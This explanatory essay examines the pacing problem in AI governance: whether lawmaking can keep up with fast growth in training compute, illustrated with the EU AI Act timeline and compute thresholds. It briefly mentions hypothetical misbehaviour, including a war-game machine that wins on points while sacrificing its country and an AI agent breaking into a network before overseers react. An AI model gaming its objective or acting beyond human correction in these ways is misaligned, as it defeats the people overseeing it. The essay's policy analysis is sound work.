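# The pacing problem in AI governance: can deliberation keep up with the growth of compute?

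## What the pacing problem is

The pacing problem is the gap between how fast a technology changes and how fast law and ethical oversight respond. Lawyers and ethicists have used the phrase for biotechnology, nanotechnology, robotics and other new fields. In AI governance, it mainly concerns the most powerful systems. A few companies, known as frontier developers, build these systems with computing power that multiplies every year, while a single law can take years to pass.

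The phrase "the pacing problem" is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a collection of essays by lawyers, engineers and ethicists. Gary Marchant, a law professor, contrasted the pace of science with "the lagging responsiveness of legal and ethical oversight". Later work on technology policy adopted this definition, including Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021). Marchant argues that technologies are accelerating and that legal institutions have also become slower to react.

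He adds that many statutes assume that circumstances will not change. In 1990 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act and imposed requirements on states with too much ozone in their air. It graded the requirements by how far a state exceeded the limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. Although the scale depended on this limit, the same Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to review it every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the scale stopped making sense, and a good deal of litigation followed.

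The definition covers ethics as well as law. Peter French, who directed the ethics centre that first funded the project, argues in his foreword to the volume by Marchant and colleagues that the familiar moral theories need facts that aren't yet known when a technology is new. A utilitarian who seeks the greatest happiness for the greatest number has to know how many people an invention will affect, and how. A follower of Kant must not treat people merely as means, and cannot tell whether introducing a new product would do so until its effects are known. French concludes that such theories risk being usable only in retrospect. That seems too strong, since a utilitarian can work with probabilities, though these give weak guidance when they rest on little evidence.

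### Cultural lag and the Collingridge dilemma

The idea is much older than the phrase "pacing problem". In 1922 the American sociologist William F. Ogburn called it "cultural lag". He distinguished material culture (houses, factories, machines) from adaptive culture (the customs, laws and policies by which people adjust to material things). In modern societies material culture usually changes first, and the lag is the time adaptive culture takes to follow. Ogburn thought the order could vary. The encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* mentions his example of early Buddhist India, where religion drove the other changes, as well as his better-known example of roads that took years to catch up with the speed of cars.

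Ogburn also tried to measure the lag. Clearing trees was a sensible policy while American forests were vast and settlers few. He estimated that the country needed large-scale conservation from about 1875, but it did not begin in earnest before 1904, a lag of at least a quarter of a century. One cause of such delays was that most state legislatures met only every second year. Another was that the people who need a change are often not the people who must approve it. Germany had a compensation scheme for injured workers in 1884, and the American states took decades longer even though the idea was available to them. Ogburn thought they would have acted sooner if everyone in them had worked near dangerous machines.

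Critics attacked the concept as subjective. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how the idea survived those attacks, argues that it appealed to social scientists because it let them look impartial while taking sides. In Ogburn's forest example, historians can check when conservation began, but the date it should have begun is his own judgement. Likewise, anyone who says that AI law is three years behind is relying on a view of what the law should have been three years ago.

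David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem as a dilemma, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a society can still control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

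Railways illustrate the problem. Maryland chartered the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad in 1827, and the company experimented with sails and with horses on treadmills before it settled on steam. Lawmakers could have set almost any terms then, because hardly anyone depended on railways, but they couldn't know which terms would matter. Over the following decades, railways drew in enough capital to reshape financial markets, made national monopolies in sugar, tobacco and oil possible, and turned Chicago into the hub of the Midwest. They also changed timekeeping, with each company keeping its own time, so that Pittsburgh at one point had six. Congress created its first railroad regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887, and standard time gained legal recognition only in 1918. By then a regulator could do something about freight rates, but it could not undo Chicago's rise as a hub.

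A simple inequality captures the structure. Let *k* be the time until a technology's harms become visible, *d* the time people need to deliberate and act, and *e* the time until society depends on the technology too heavily to change it cheaply. Control comes cheaply only if

*k* + *d* < *e*.

For the railways, *k* + *d* was about sixty years, and *e* was surely shorter. The Collingridge dilemma becomes a pacing problem when technologies spread faster, because *e* shrinks and a legislature that takes as long as it always did can now act too late.

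The three times also depend on one another. People often discover a harm only because millions are already using the product, and wide use also makes the product hard to withdraw. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, holds that the tension between knowledge and control is more fundamental than Collingridge's sequence of early and late. If so, good timing alone will not remove the tension.

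### Three gaps under one name

Writers on the pacing problem often conflate three gaps that need different responses. Law can lag behind technology, knowledge of risks can lag behind capability, and moral agreement can lag behind both.

The ozone rules lagged behind what people already knew. Everyone involved could see the mismatch, and a competent amendment would have fixed it. Faster or more flexible lawmaking helps close this kind of gap.

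In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) give several reasons why governments struggle to keep pace with technology, and expect AI to make matters worse by speeding up science in general. Developers know more than the officials who oversee them and pay salaries that governments cannot match, while interest groups lobby to keep arrangements that suit them. These are problems of distribution, because the knowledge or talent exists but governments lack it. Chatham House gives the example of regulators who could not inspect the algorithms that social media companies use to promote content. A duty to disclose would narrow that gap. Clarke and Whittlestone's remaining reason is the Collingridge dilemma, where the developers do not understand the risk either. Disclosure cannot help there, so someone has to do the research or wait for the evidence.

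Moral disagreement can persist even when there are good laws and good evidence. Clarke and Whittlestone raise the possibility that AI will one day help create digital people, computer simulations of persons who might be as conscious as anyone alive. Even if engineers knew precisely how to build them and lawyers had a bill ready, it would still be an open question whether a world with digital people would be better than the present one. The answer depends partly on values, so more experiments would settle only part of the question.

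In the inequality, ignorance of risks lengthens *k*, while slow procedure and moral disagreement lengthen *d*. A parliament can shorten its procedure by changing its own rules, but it has no comparable way to make its citizens agree.

### Compute and scaling

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, study and run AI systems. They measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition, multiplication or other arithmetic step on numbers that can have a fractional part.

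During training, a language model predicts text one small piece (a token) at a time, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce its errors. For the common type of model a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take some 190 years over it. Ten thousand such chips, running flat out, would finish in just under a week. Real chips fall well short of their top speed, so real runs take longer, but a company with the money can shorten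 the job by adding hardware. A legislature has nothing equivalent to buy.

Scaling means making AI systems more capable by using more compute, together with more data or larger models. As compute has grown, a model's average error in predicting text has fallen along a fairly smooth curve, and each equal percentage reduction in error has required multiplying compute by a similar factor. Developers can use the curve to estimate a model's error before they train it. They are much worse at predicting which abilities or dangers will come with a given error, so with each larger model, capability can again get ahead of knowledge about risk.

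Only part of a developer's compute goes into scaling. Some is used to run finished models for customers, some goes to capability research, which includes the experiments and training runs that lead to stronger systems, and some goes to safety research, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities and studying how they work inside. A chip that is serving customers can't run safety tests at the same time, so developers have to decide which uses to prioritize. A company could keep buying chips and still slow the advance of its strongest systems if it used the new chips for customers or safety work. These categories overlap, since research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it easier to sell and may also make it safer.

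### Deliberation and who does it

Deliberation means gathering evidence, weighing reasons and values, hearing those affected, and making decisions that people can justify and later revise. Genus and Stirling review a school of thought called responsible innovation, which divides similar work into four parts. Its proponents want innovators to anticipate possible effects without claiming to predict them, invite and listen to a wide range of people, reflect on their own purposes, and use what they learn to change the direction and pace of their work.

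Public deliberation often lacks the power to revise decisions. Genus and Stirling report the criticism that public engagement has stayed at the margins while the important commitments are made elsewhere, often earlier. They also warn that attention can shift from which path to choose to how to carry out one that powerful interests have already chosen. A consultation held after a decision has become irreversible is not deliberation in the full sense, because nobody can revise the decision.

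Several groups deliberate about AI, and they work at different speeds. Engineers choose what to test before a release and judge whether an odd result justifies a delay. Company boards approve spending and accept or refuse risks, sometimes within days. The introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues describes an ideal division of labour outside the company, in which legislators turn voters' interests and principles into statutes, regulators work out those principles in detailed rules, and judges apply them to particular disputes. The public votes, answers consultations, protests, and lives with the outcome.

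No single group has both the information and the authority that deliberation needs. Engineers are closest to the facts but have no mandate from the people their decisions affect, while legislators have the mandate but usually lack the facts. According to the same introduction, lawmakers cannot find suitable principles for a technology they do not understand, or apply the principles they already have. Moving information and authority between the groups takes additional time, even when each group works quickly.

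The parts of the work also differ in what limits their speed. A laboratory with enough compute can run a thousand tests at once. But more compute does not make slow harms to people appear sooner, and citizens who have just heard of a technology need time to decide whether to object to it.

Pacing the frontier, which means deliberately limiting how fast the strongest AI systems advance, is a proposed remedy for the pacing problem. It would lengthen *e* in the inequality above. Legal scholars have mostly tried to shorten *d* instead, because they doubted that anyone would hold back a technology with large economic or military value. Other writers see less need for either. They think slow law is partly a good thing, because it leaves room for useful inventions that an early, poorly informed rule would have blocked.

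Much of the case for slowing AI depends on the claim that people cannot speed up every part of deliberation as much as they like. The question is therefore which parts stay slow and whether scaling should wait for them.

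## How fast compute grows and how fast rules are made

Since 2020, the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold each year, doubling every 5.2 months. This estimate comes from *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard by the research institute Epoch AI, which gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year.

The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Sales growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI can't yet tell a real slowdown from a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. These figures are all estimates based on company accounts, analysts and press reports. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could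 be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way, and they count chips on delivery, which can be some time before they are switched on.

Training runs have outgrown the chip supply partly because developers train for longer. Run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year, so the hardware behind a single run has grown about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4). If that rate and the 2.6-fold growth in total capacity both continued, one run's share of the world's AI chips would grow by more than a third every year, which cannot go on indefinitely. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects the leading developers to reach that length around 2027. After that, they would need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate. Epoch AI also expects total chip production to limit the top companies' growth once they hold a much larger share of the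 world's compute.

The largest training runs may already be growing more slowly than the fivefold trend. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵. That is a 24-fold increase in 28 months, or a little under fourfold a year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies are using a lot of their compute to experiment with training methods before they commit to another very large run. Developers may also have trained bigger models without disclosing it. A doubling every six months, which is fourfold a year, is therefore a reasonably cautious figure to compare with the speed of lawmaking.

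### Capability in hours of human work

A hundred times more compute does not make a model a hundred times more capable or dangerous. Comparing the growth of compute with the pace of lawmaking therefore requires some measure of how added compute changes a model's capabilities and risks.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures their capability by how long the tasks they can complete take people. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, it then fits a curve showing how the success rate changes with the time a task takes a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, however long the agent takes.

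Globaia, which displays METR's data as of April 2026, shows the time horizon of the best models doubling every 129 days from 2023 onward. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that it had doubled faster since 2024, every 89 days, though METR later corrected its method and lowered recent values by up to a fifth. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes, while Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, had one of at least 16 hours.

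The estimate is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To measure the newest models properly, METR would need many more long tasks and people to spend days on each. Until it has these, the time horizon cannot show whether progress sped up or slowed down over the rest of 2026. The tasks also have clear criteria for success, which much office work lacks, so the time horizon is a poor guide to how many jobs AI can do.

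### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, on 21 April 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, after 39 months and eleven days. If compute doubles every six months, the growth over that time is

2^(39.36/6) = 2^6.56 ≈ 94.

At Epoch AI's central rate of fivefold a year, the result is nearly 200.

More waiting periods followed the AI Act's entry into force. Duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began to apply in August 2025, but The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that companies had another year to comply. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

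The duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, were due to apply from the same day. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them, largely because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

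| Date | Step | Months since proposal | Growth in compute if it doubles every six months | Growth at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Proposal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force | 39 | 94 | 200 |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose duties apply | 51 | 380 | 980 |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties | 63 | 1,500 | 4,900 |
| 2 December 2027 | Most high-risk duties | 79 | 9,600 | 42,000 |
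| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products | 87 | 24,000 | 120,000 |

The last two rows assume that growth continues at the same rate, but it may well slow if training run length and chip supply become limits around 2027.

April 2021 is also a harsh starting point for the general-purpose duties, because the original proposal did not contain them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the bill was still being negotiated, and the negotiators added rules for such models and settled them in December 2023. This took only about a year because they could add the rules to an existing bill. Measured from the release of ChatGPT, enforcement took 44 months, during which compute would have grown about 160-fold. Part of the 39 months between the proposal and its entry into force was spent adding the new duties, but nobody could enforce them until two years after that.

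### Rulemaking in the United States

The United States has no comparable general statute on AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a count of more than 150 AI bills that members of Congress proposed in the 2023–2024 session. In many fields, though, Congress has already delegated power to federal agencies, which write detailed rules under older statutes. An agency normally drafts a rule, studies its costs, publishes it as a proposal, takes public comments, answers them and issues a final version. The White House reviews the more important rules, and opponents can challenge the result in court.

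The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, studied sixteen rules in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) and found that they took about four years on average to complete, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), it examined 58 standards that the federal workplace safety agency had issued since 1981. These took more than seven years on average, and the slowest took nineteen. At a doubling every six months, compute grows 256-fold in four years and about 16,000-fold in seven.

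Dickinson, a law professor, attributes these delays to ossification, meaning that legislators, presidents and courts have added so many procedural requirements that agencies now avoid making or updating rules. Many issue informal guidance instead, which is quicker but gives the public less say. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee disputed this in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), a study of federal rules between 1950 and 1990, which found that agencies could issue many rules fairly quickly. Richard Pierce, another law professor, replied that most of the rules they counted were minor, while the complaint is about important and controversial ones. Both sides can be right, in which case we can learn little about AI rules from the average rule. A rule that cost frontier developers a lot of money would attract lawsuits and lobbying, so the workplace safety standards are probably a better guide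 to how long it would take.

### How a fixed threshold ages

A rule can also fall behind after it takes effect. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Its developer must test it, including with deliberate attacks, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

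When negotiators agreed on the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in late 2023, GPT-4 was at about twice that level and few other models had reached it. Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly known models at or above the threshold, and 22 more that it thinks fall below but can't rule out. Its list ends with models from mid-2025, so the current number is higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

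Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is above or below a compute threshold. When developers publish the number of parameters and the amount of training data, Epoch AI calculates the compute from them. Otherwise it may have to infer the compute from how well the model performs on standard tests. When it tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put many models on the wrong side of the threshold. Developers know their own figures, so this is mainly a problem for people who want to check them.

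A higher threshold would help only for a limited time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. If training compute for the largest models grows fivefold a year, a threshold set at a fixed fraction of that compute has to rise tenfold about every seventeen months.

A threshold should not necessarily rise with the size of the largest models, however. If 10²⁵ FLOP is meant to mark a dangerous level of ability, the existence of bigger models doesn't make a model of that size any safer. Developers also learn to get more out of the same compute, so a 10²⁵ FLOP model from 2026 is likely to be more capable than one from 2023, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Raising it makes more sense if its purpose is to identify the few models whose abilities nobody has seen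 before. Regulators need to know which purpose the threshold serves before they can call it out of date.

The threshold also doesn't count the compute a model uses after training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large gains from letting models work through intermediate steps before they answer, particularly in mathematics, software engineering and science. This takes more compute for each answer but leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one token. A thousand-token answer therefore takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, while ten million tokens of work on a hard problem takes about 2 × 10¹⁸. The second use may achieve far more, but the legal total stays at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in both cases, below the threshold.

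Most compute for research also goes uncounted. The Act's preamble includes initial training, later refinement and the production of artificial training data, but not the experiments through which a company learns how to train the model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went into the final training runs of the models the company released.

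The Act lets the Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, a measure the Commission adopts itself. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months (or six, if either asks for more time). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria other than training compute. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The designation power could cover a small model that becomes dangerous through heavy use of compute at run time, but only if the Commission identifies the model.

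The Commission has been slow to use the quicker procedure on the threshold. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states that September on plans to update it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed the review among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update. More than eight months had passed since the July report, enough for compute to grow about 2.6-fold. A full legislative procedure would have taken longer,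 but the procedure did not cause this delay.

### Slow adoption

Growth in compute may be the wrong measure of how fast rules need to be made. People feel the effects of most technologies when they use them, and organisations adopt new tools much more slowly than developers build them. The US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses found that 3.7% of firms were using AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023 and 9.7% in August 2025. Adoption therefore grew 2.6-fold in about two years, while compute would have grown about 15-fold. The Bureau has since widened its question, so its later, higher figures are not directly comparable.

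Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish advances in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, in which people and organisations change their habits to benefit from those products. They think adoption takes decades. For example, factory owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they had rearranged their buildings, production lines and workforce around many small motors, which took about forty years. In the inequality *k* + *d* < *e*, slow adoption lengthens *e*, so legislators have more time than the growth of compute suggests.

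Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, they report, though the share of users is probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to the comparison with the personal computer, since anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free while a computer was a major purchase. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

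They have a strong case where harm depends on widespread use. Hiring software can't treat an applicant unfairly until an employer buys it. The EU's high-risk duties cover this kind of use, so the 9,600-fold growth in the table greatly overstates the harm from postponing them. The argument is much weaker for harms that need only a few users. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and government-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and such an attack can hit a hospital that uses no AI itself. For these risks, the relevant time is how long it takes for a capable model to first reach someone willing to misuse it.

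### Quick laws

Some laws have taken less time than average. China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the rules took effect that August. California's 2025 frontier AI law took less than nine months. For the EU's Omnibus, Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) dates the Commission's proposal to 19 November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council signed the law less than eight months later, on 8 July 2026.

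The Omnibus moved so fast partly because the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and companies would have had to comply with them without finished standards. The new law came into force six days before that deadline. Negotiators from the institutions had settled the text in advance, and the Council of the EU (2026) records that the Parliament adopted their compromise amendment on 16 June and no others. Legislators can agree more quickly to give everyone more time than to impose a new burden. The Chinese case shows that a government can also impose new duties within months, but the regulator there did not need to win over an elected parliament. Neither case shows how quickly a democracy could pass strict limits on frontier AI over the objections of the affected companies.

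### Does law really trail technology?

Some scholars reject the idea that law and technology are in a race. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and society at Harvard, holds that they shape each other, a process she calls co-production. Patents, liability rules, public funding and contracts all influence which technologies people build. On this view, the claim that law always lags is misleading and convenient for inventors, because it leaves them to choose the direction of technology while everyone else reacts.

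AI fits her description reasonably well. Copyright law affects which texts a company can train on, and permits for power stations affect where it can build a data centre. But even if legal choices helped to produce the rapid growth in compute, that does not speed up the next one. The point matters more for deciding who is responsible, since a government that subsidises data centres can hardly claim it had no part in their growth.

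Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, thinks the complaint that law can't keep up is too vague. Most new technology needs no new law. *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) identifies four situations in which new technology does cause legal problems: people may want special rules for a new activity, they may be unsure how an old rule applies to it, an old rule may cover too much or too little, or the reason for the rule may have disappeared. Her scheme is more useful than a single measure of lag, such as the 94-fold growth in compute, because it helps legislators see which part of a law to amend. The 10²⁵ threshold, for example, may cover too many models when judged by training compute and too few when judged by compute at run time. Changing the number would address only the first problem.

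Dickinson argues that lawmakers should not try to keep pace with technology even if they could. Courts have long dealt with fraud, negligence and broken contracts, and the same principles apply to chatbots as to the printing press. Laws written for a specific technology tend to go out of date and to favour the large companies that help write them, and legislators who act early have to guess what will matter. The compute threshold fits his argument, because critics were already questioning it before anyone could enforce the duties attached to it.

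General law works best, however, when a court can identify who caused the harm and make them pay for it. It mostly acts after the event, and the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it could pay. This is acceptable for a defamatory chatbot answer, where damages can partly repair the harm. It would be little use after a disaster that killed many people or destroyed the company. For risks of that size, someone has to decide beforehand what developers may build, and the time available for that decision does depend on how fast developers are scaling.

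## The argument for settling purposes before scaling

Deciding in advance what developers may build requires judging systems that don't exist yet. Since 1960, several writers have argued that people should try anyway, and settle what a powerful machine is for before anyone commits the resources to build it. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) applies this idea to compute with the rule that "purpose and judgment must precede compute capital", where "compute capital" means the money and hardware a company puts into training.

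The argument holds only if some choices about AI are hard to reverse, if people can learn enough in advance to choose well, and if the mistakes that waiting prevents would be worse than the delay. It also assumes that someone is entitled to decide what AI is for.

### Machines that act faster than people can correct them

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he disputed the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that they can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program that reviewed past games, adjusted how it weighed pieces and positions, and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

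Wiener thought people could eventually work out why such a machine behaves as it does. But this may take them longer than the machine takes to finish its task, and then their criticism comes too late. He compared their situation to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but the patient can't feel the body's position and so can't stand up. A working off switch doesn't help people who learn too late that they should use it. In another of his examples, a factory owner sets his machines to make as many bottles as possible, and unsaleable stock bankrupts him before he learns he should have stopped six months earlier.

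If correction will come too late, the instructions have to be right from the start. Wiener wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He expected armies to use learning machines in a push-button war. Nobody could train the machines on real wars, so they would learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country.

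This demand applies only to machines so fast and irrevocable that people can't usefully interfere once they have started them. Amin and colleagues extend it to frontier training in general, which often doesn't meet that condition. A company can stop a training run halfway, losing only time and money, and move its chips to other work. It can also withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers. Other steps do meet the condition. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall them all. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks without step-by-step supervision, could break into a computer network before anyone has read the first alert.

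### A century in a decade

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, gave the argument a moral basis in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He observed that earlier ethics dealt mostly with people who live near one another at the same time, because human action seldom reached further. Modern technology affects people who are not yet born, so the duty to look ahead has grown with the power to act. Jonas proposed that people should act only in ways compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. When forecasts conflict and the stakes are that high, he wanted people to give more weight to the bad forecast, because he thought the right to risk one's own life does not extend to risking the existence of humanity.

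In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that each year the compute available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold and the work developers get from each unit of compute grows about tenfold, so the amount of research AI could do grows about 25-fold. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. While AI contributes little, its growth barely affects the total. If AI ever did as much research as all humans combined, total research effort would grow about thirteenfold in the following year, because the AI half would grow about 25-fold while the human half barely changed.

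To show how this would affect decisions, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the history of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The United States starts building an atomic bomb in October 1926 and drops it on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The danger is that people would still think, learn and negotiate at the old speed. If they also thought ten times faster, nothing important would change. Otherwise, it would be as if technology advanced at its usual rate but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

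The forecast extends current trends well beyond anything observed. It also depends on slow physical work, such as building factories, not holding up everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug development and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics. According to a forum post introducing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they expect very rapid progress even if compute stops growing soon, provided AI can take over from human researchers.

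Even if they are right, people can leave many questions for later, when AI systems that reliably do what people intend could help answer them faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse make exceptions for problems that will arise before this help arrives, such as a small group using AI to seize a government, and for opportunities that will close, such as treaties that take years to negotiate. They also want developers to work out in advance what an AI should do in rare, high-stakes situations. For example, developers would have to decide how sure an AI must be that a president's order violates the constitution before it refuses.

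That is a modern form of Wiener's concern about purposes, but MacAskill and Moorhouse don't conclude that scaling has to wait for the answers. One of their suggestions is to begin the acceleration earlier, so that it spreads over more years and its peak is slower.

### Calculation and judgement

If AI systems could judge what they should be for, people could scale them first and settle their purposes later. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued against leaving such questions to machines. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement.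 He concluded that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, people should not give them tasks that demand wisdom.

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar distinction, between "reckoning" and judgement, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). By reckoning he meant what he elsewhere called the "calculative rationality" at which computers excel. The University of Toronto, where he taught, summarized his idea of judgement as dispassionate and deliberative thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. He thought that even the most powerful reckoning differs in kind from judgement. If he was right, more compute alone will not produce judgement. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he concluded that people need to know what kind of intelligence AI has before they regulate it or assign it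 tasks.

Amin and colleagues also credit Smith with a doctrine of "Strategic Computing", which holds that purpose comes before compute, and they cite works of his from 1985, 1996 and 2019. The attribution is almost certainly mistaken. Strategic Computing was a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US military, began in 1983 to develop AI for uses such as driverless vehicles and the management of naval battles. Smith was one of its critics, and in the mid-1980s he published an assessment with Severo Ornstein and Lucy Suchman that warned against relying on such systems in unpredictable military situations.

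The rule about compute seems to combine Smith's distinction with ideas from business strategy, since the preprint also cites Michael Porter and Richard Rumelt, who write about how companies choose what not to do. The rule may still be a good one, but *The Moral Check* offers little evidence for it, despite reviewing 130 studies. Its research questions concern which guardrails exist, how well they last, how developers behave, and how to build an audit tool with a numerical score. None covers whether projects turn out better when people settle their purposes first.

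Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, thinks Smith's idea of judgement is highly idealised and has less clear implications for the use of AI than Smith supposed. Few human decisions would meet his standard. A hurried clerk may treat applicants less fairly than a program that merely calculates, so a machine's lack of judgement in Smith's sense isn't enough to decide which tasks it should have.

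The case for settling purposes early holds even if machines can have judgement, because people can't yet tell when to trust it. If they doubt a system's purposes, the system's own assurance gives them little reason to stop doubting, so they need another way to check.

### Can people know enough in advance?

Anticipatory ethics is the attempt to identify a technology's moral problems early. Seth Lazar's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) defends it but lists some of its failures. Early critics of the internet predicted that it would trap people in echo chambers, but the effects turned out to be more complicated. Later critics predicted that targeted advertising would let technology companies control people, but its effects were modest. When language models became fluent, some commentators expected fake content to destroy democratic institutions, and that forecast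 was also premature.

Lazar traces many such errors to technological determinism, the belief that one can predict what a technology will do to society from its internal properties alone. This belief ignores the institutions that the technology enters and the unexpected ways people use it. He would replace predictions with conditional questions. An ethicist can ask what AI agents would do in an economy dominated by a few large technology platforms without knowing whether the agents will succeed. Lazar answers that they would tend to concentrate power further, a hazard that designers and lawmakers can work against even if they are unsure how large it is.

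Lazar limits the method to what he calls the technological horizon, the futures that people can reasonably understand from existing AI and existing institutions. His best example of its success is research on biased software. Researchers showed that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities, and Lazar believes their warnings are why the harm has been smaller than many feared. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings, so the claim is hard to test. The example is also only partly a case of foresight, because *Gender Shades* (2018), a well-known study that Lazar cites, measured errors in products that companies were already selling.

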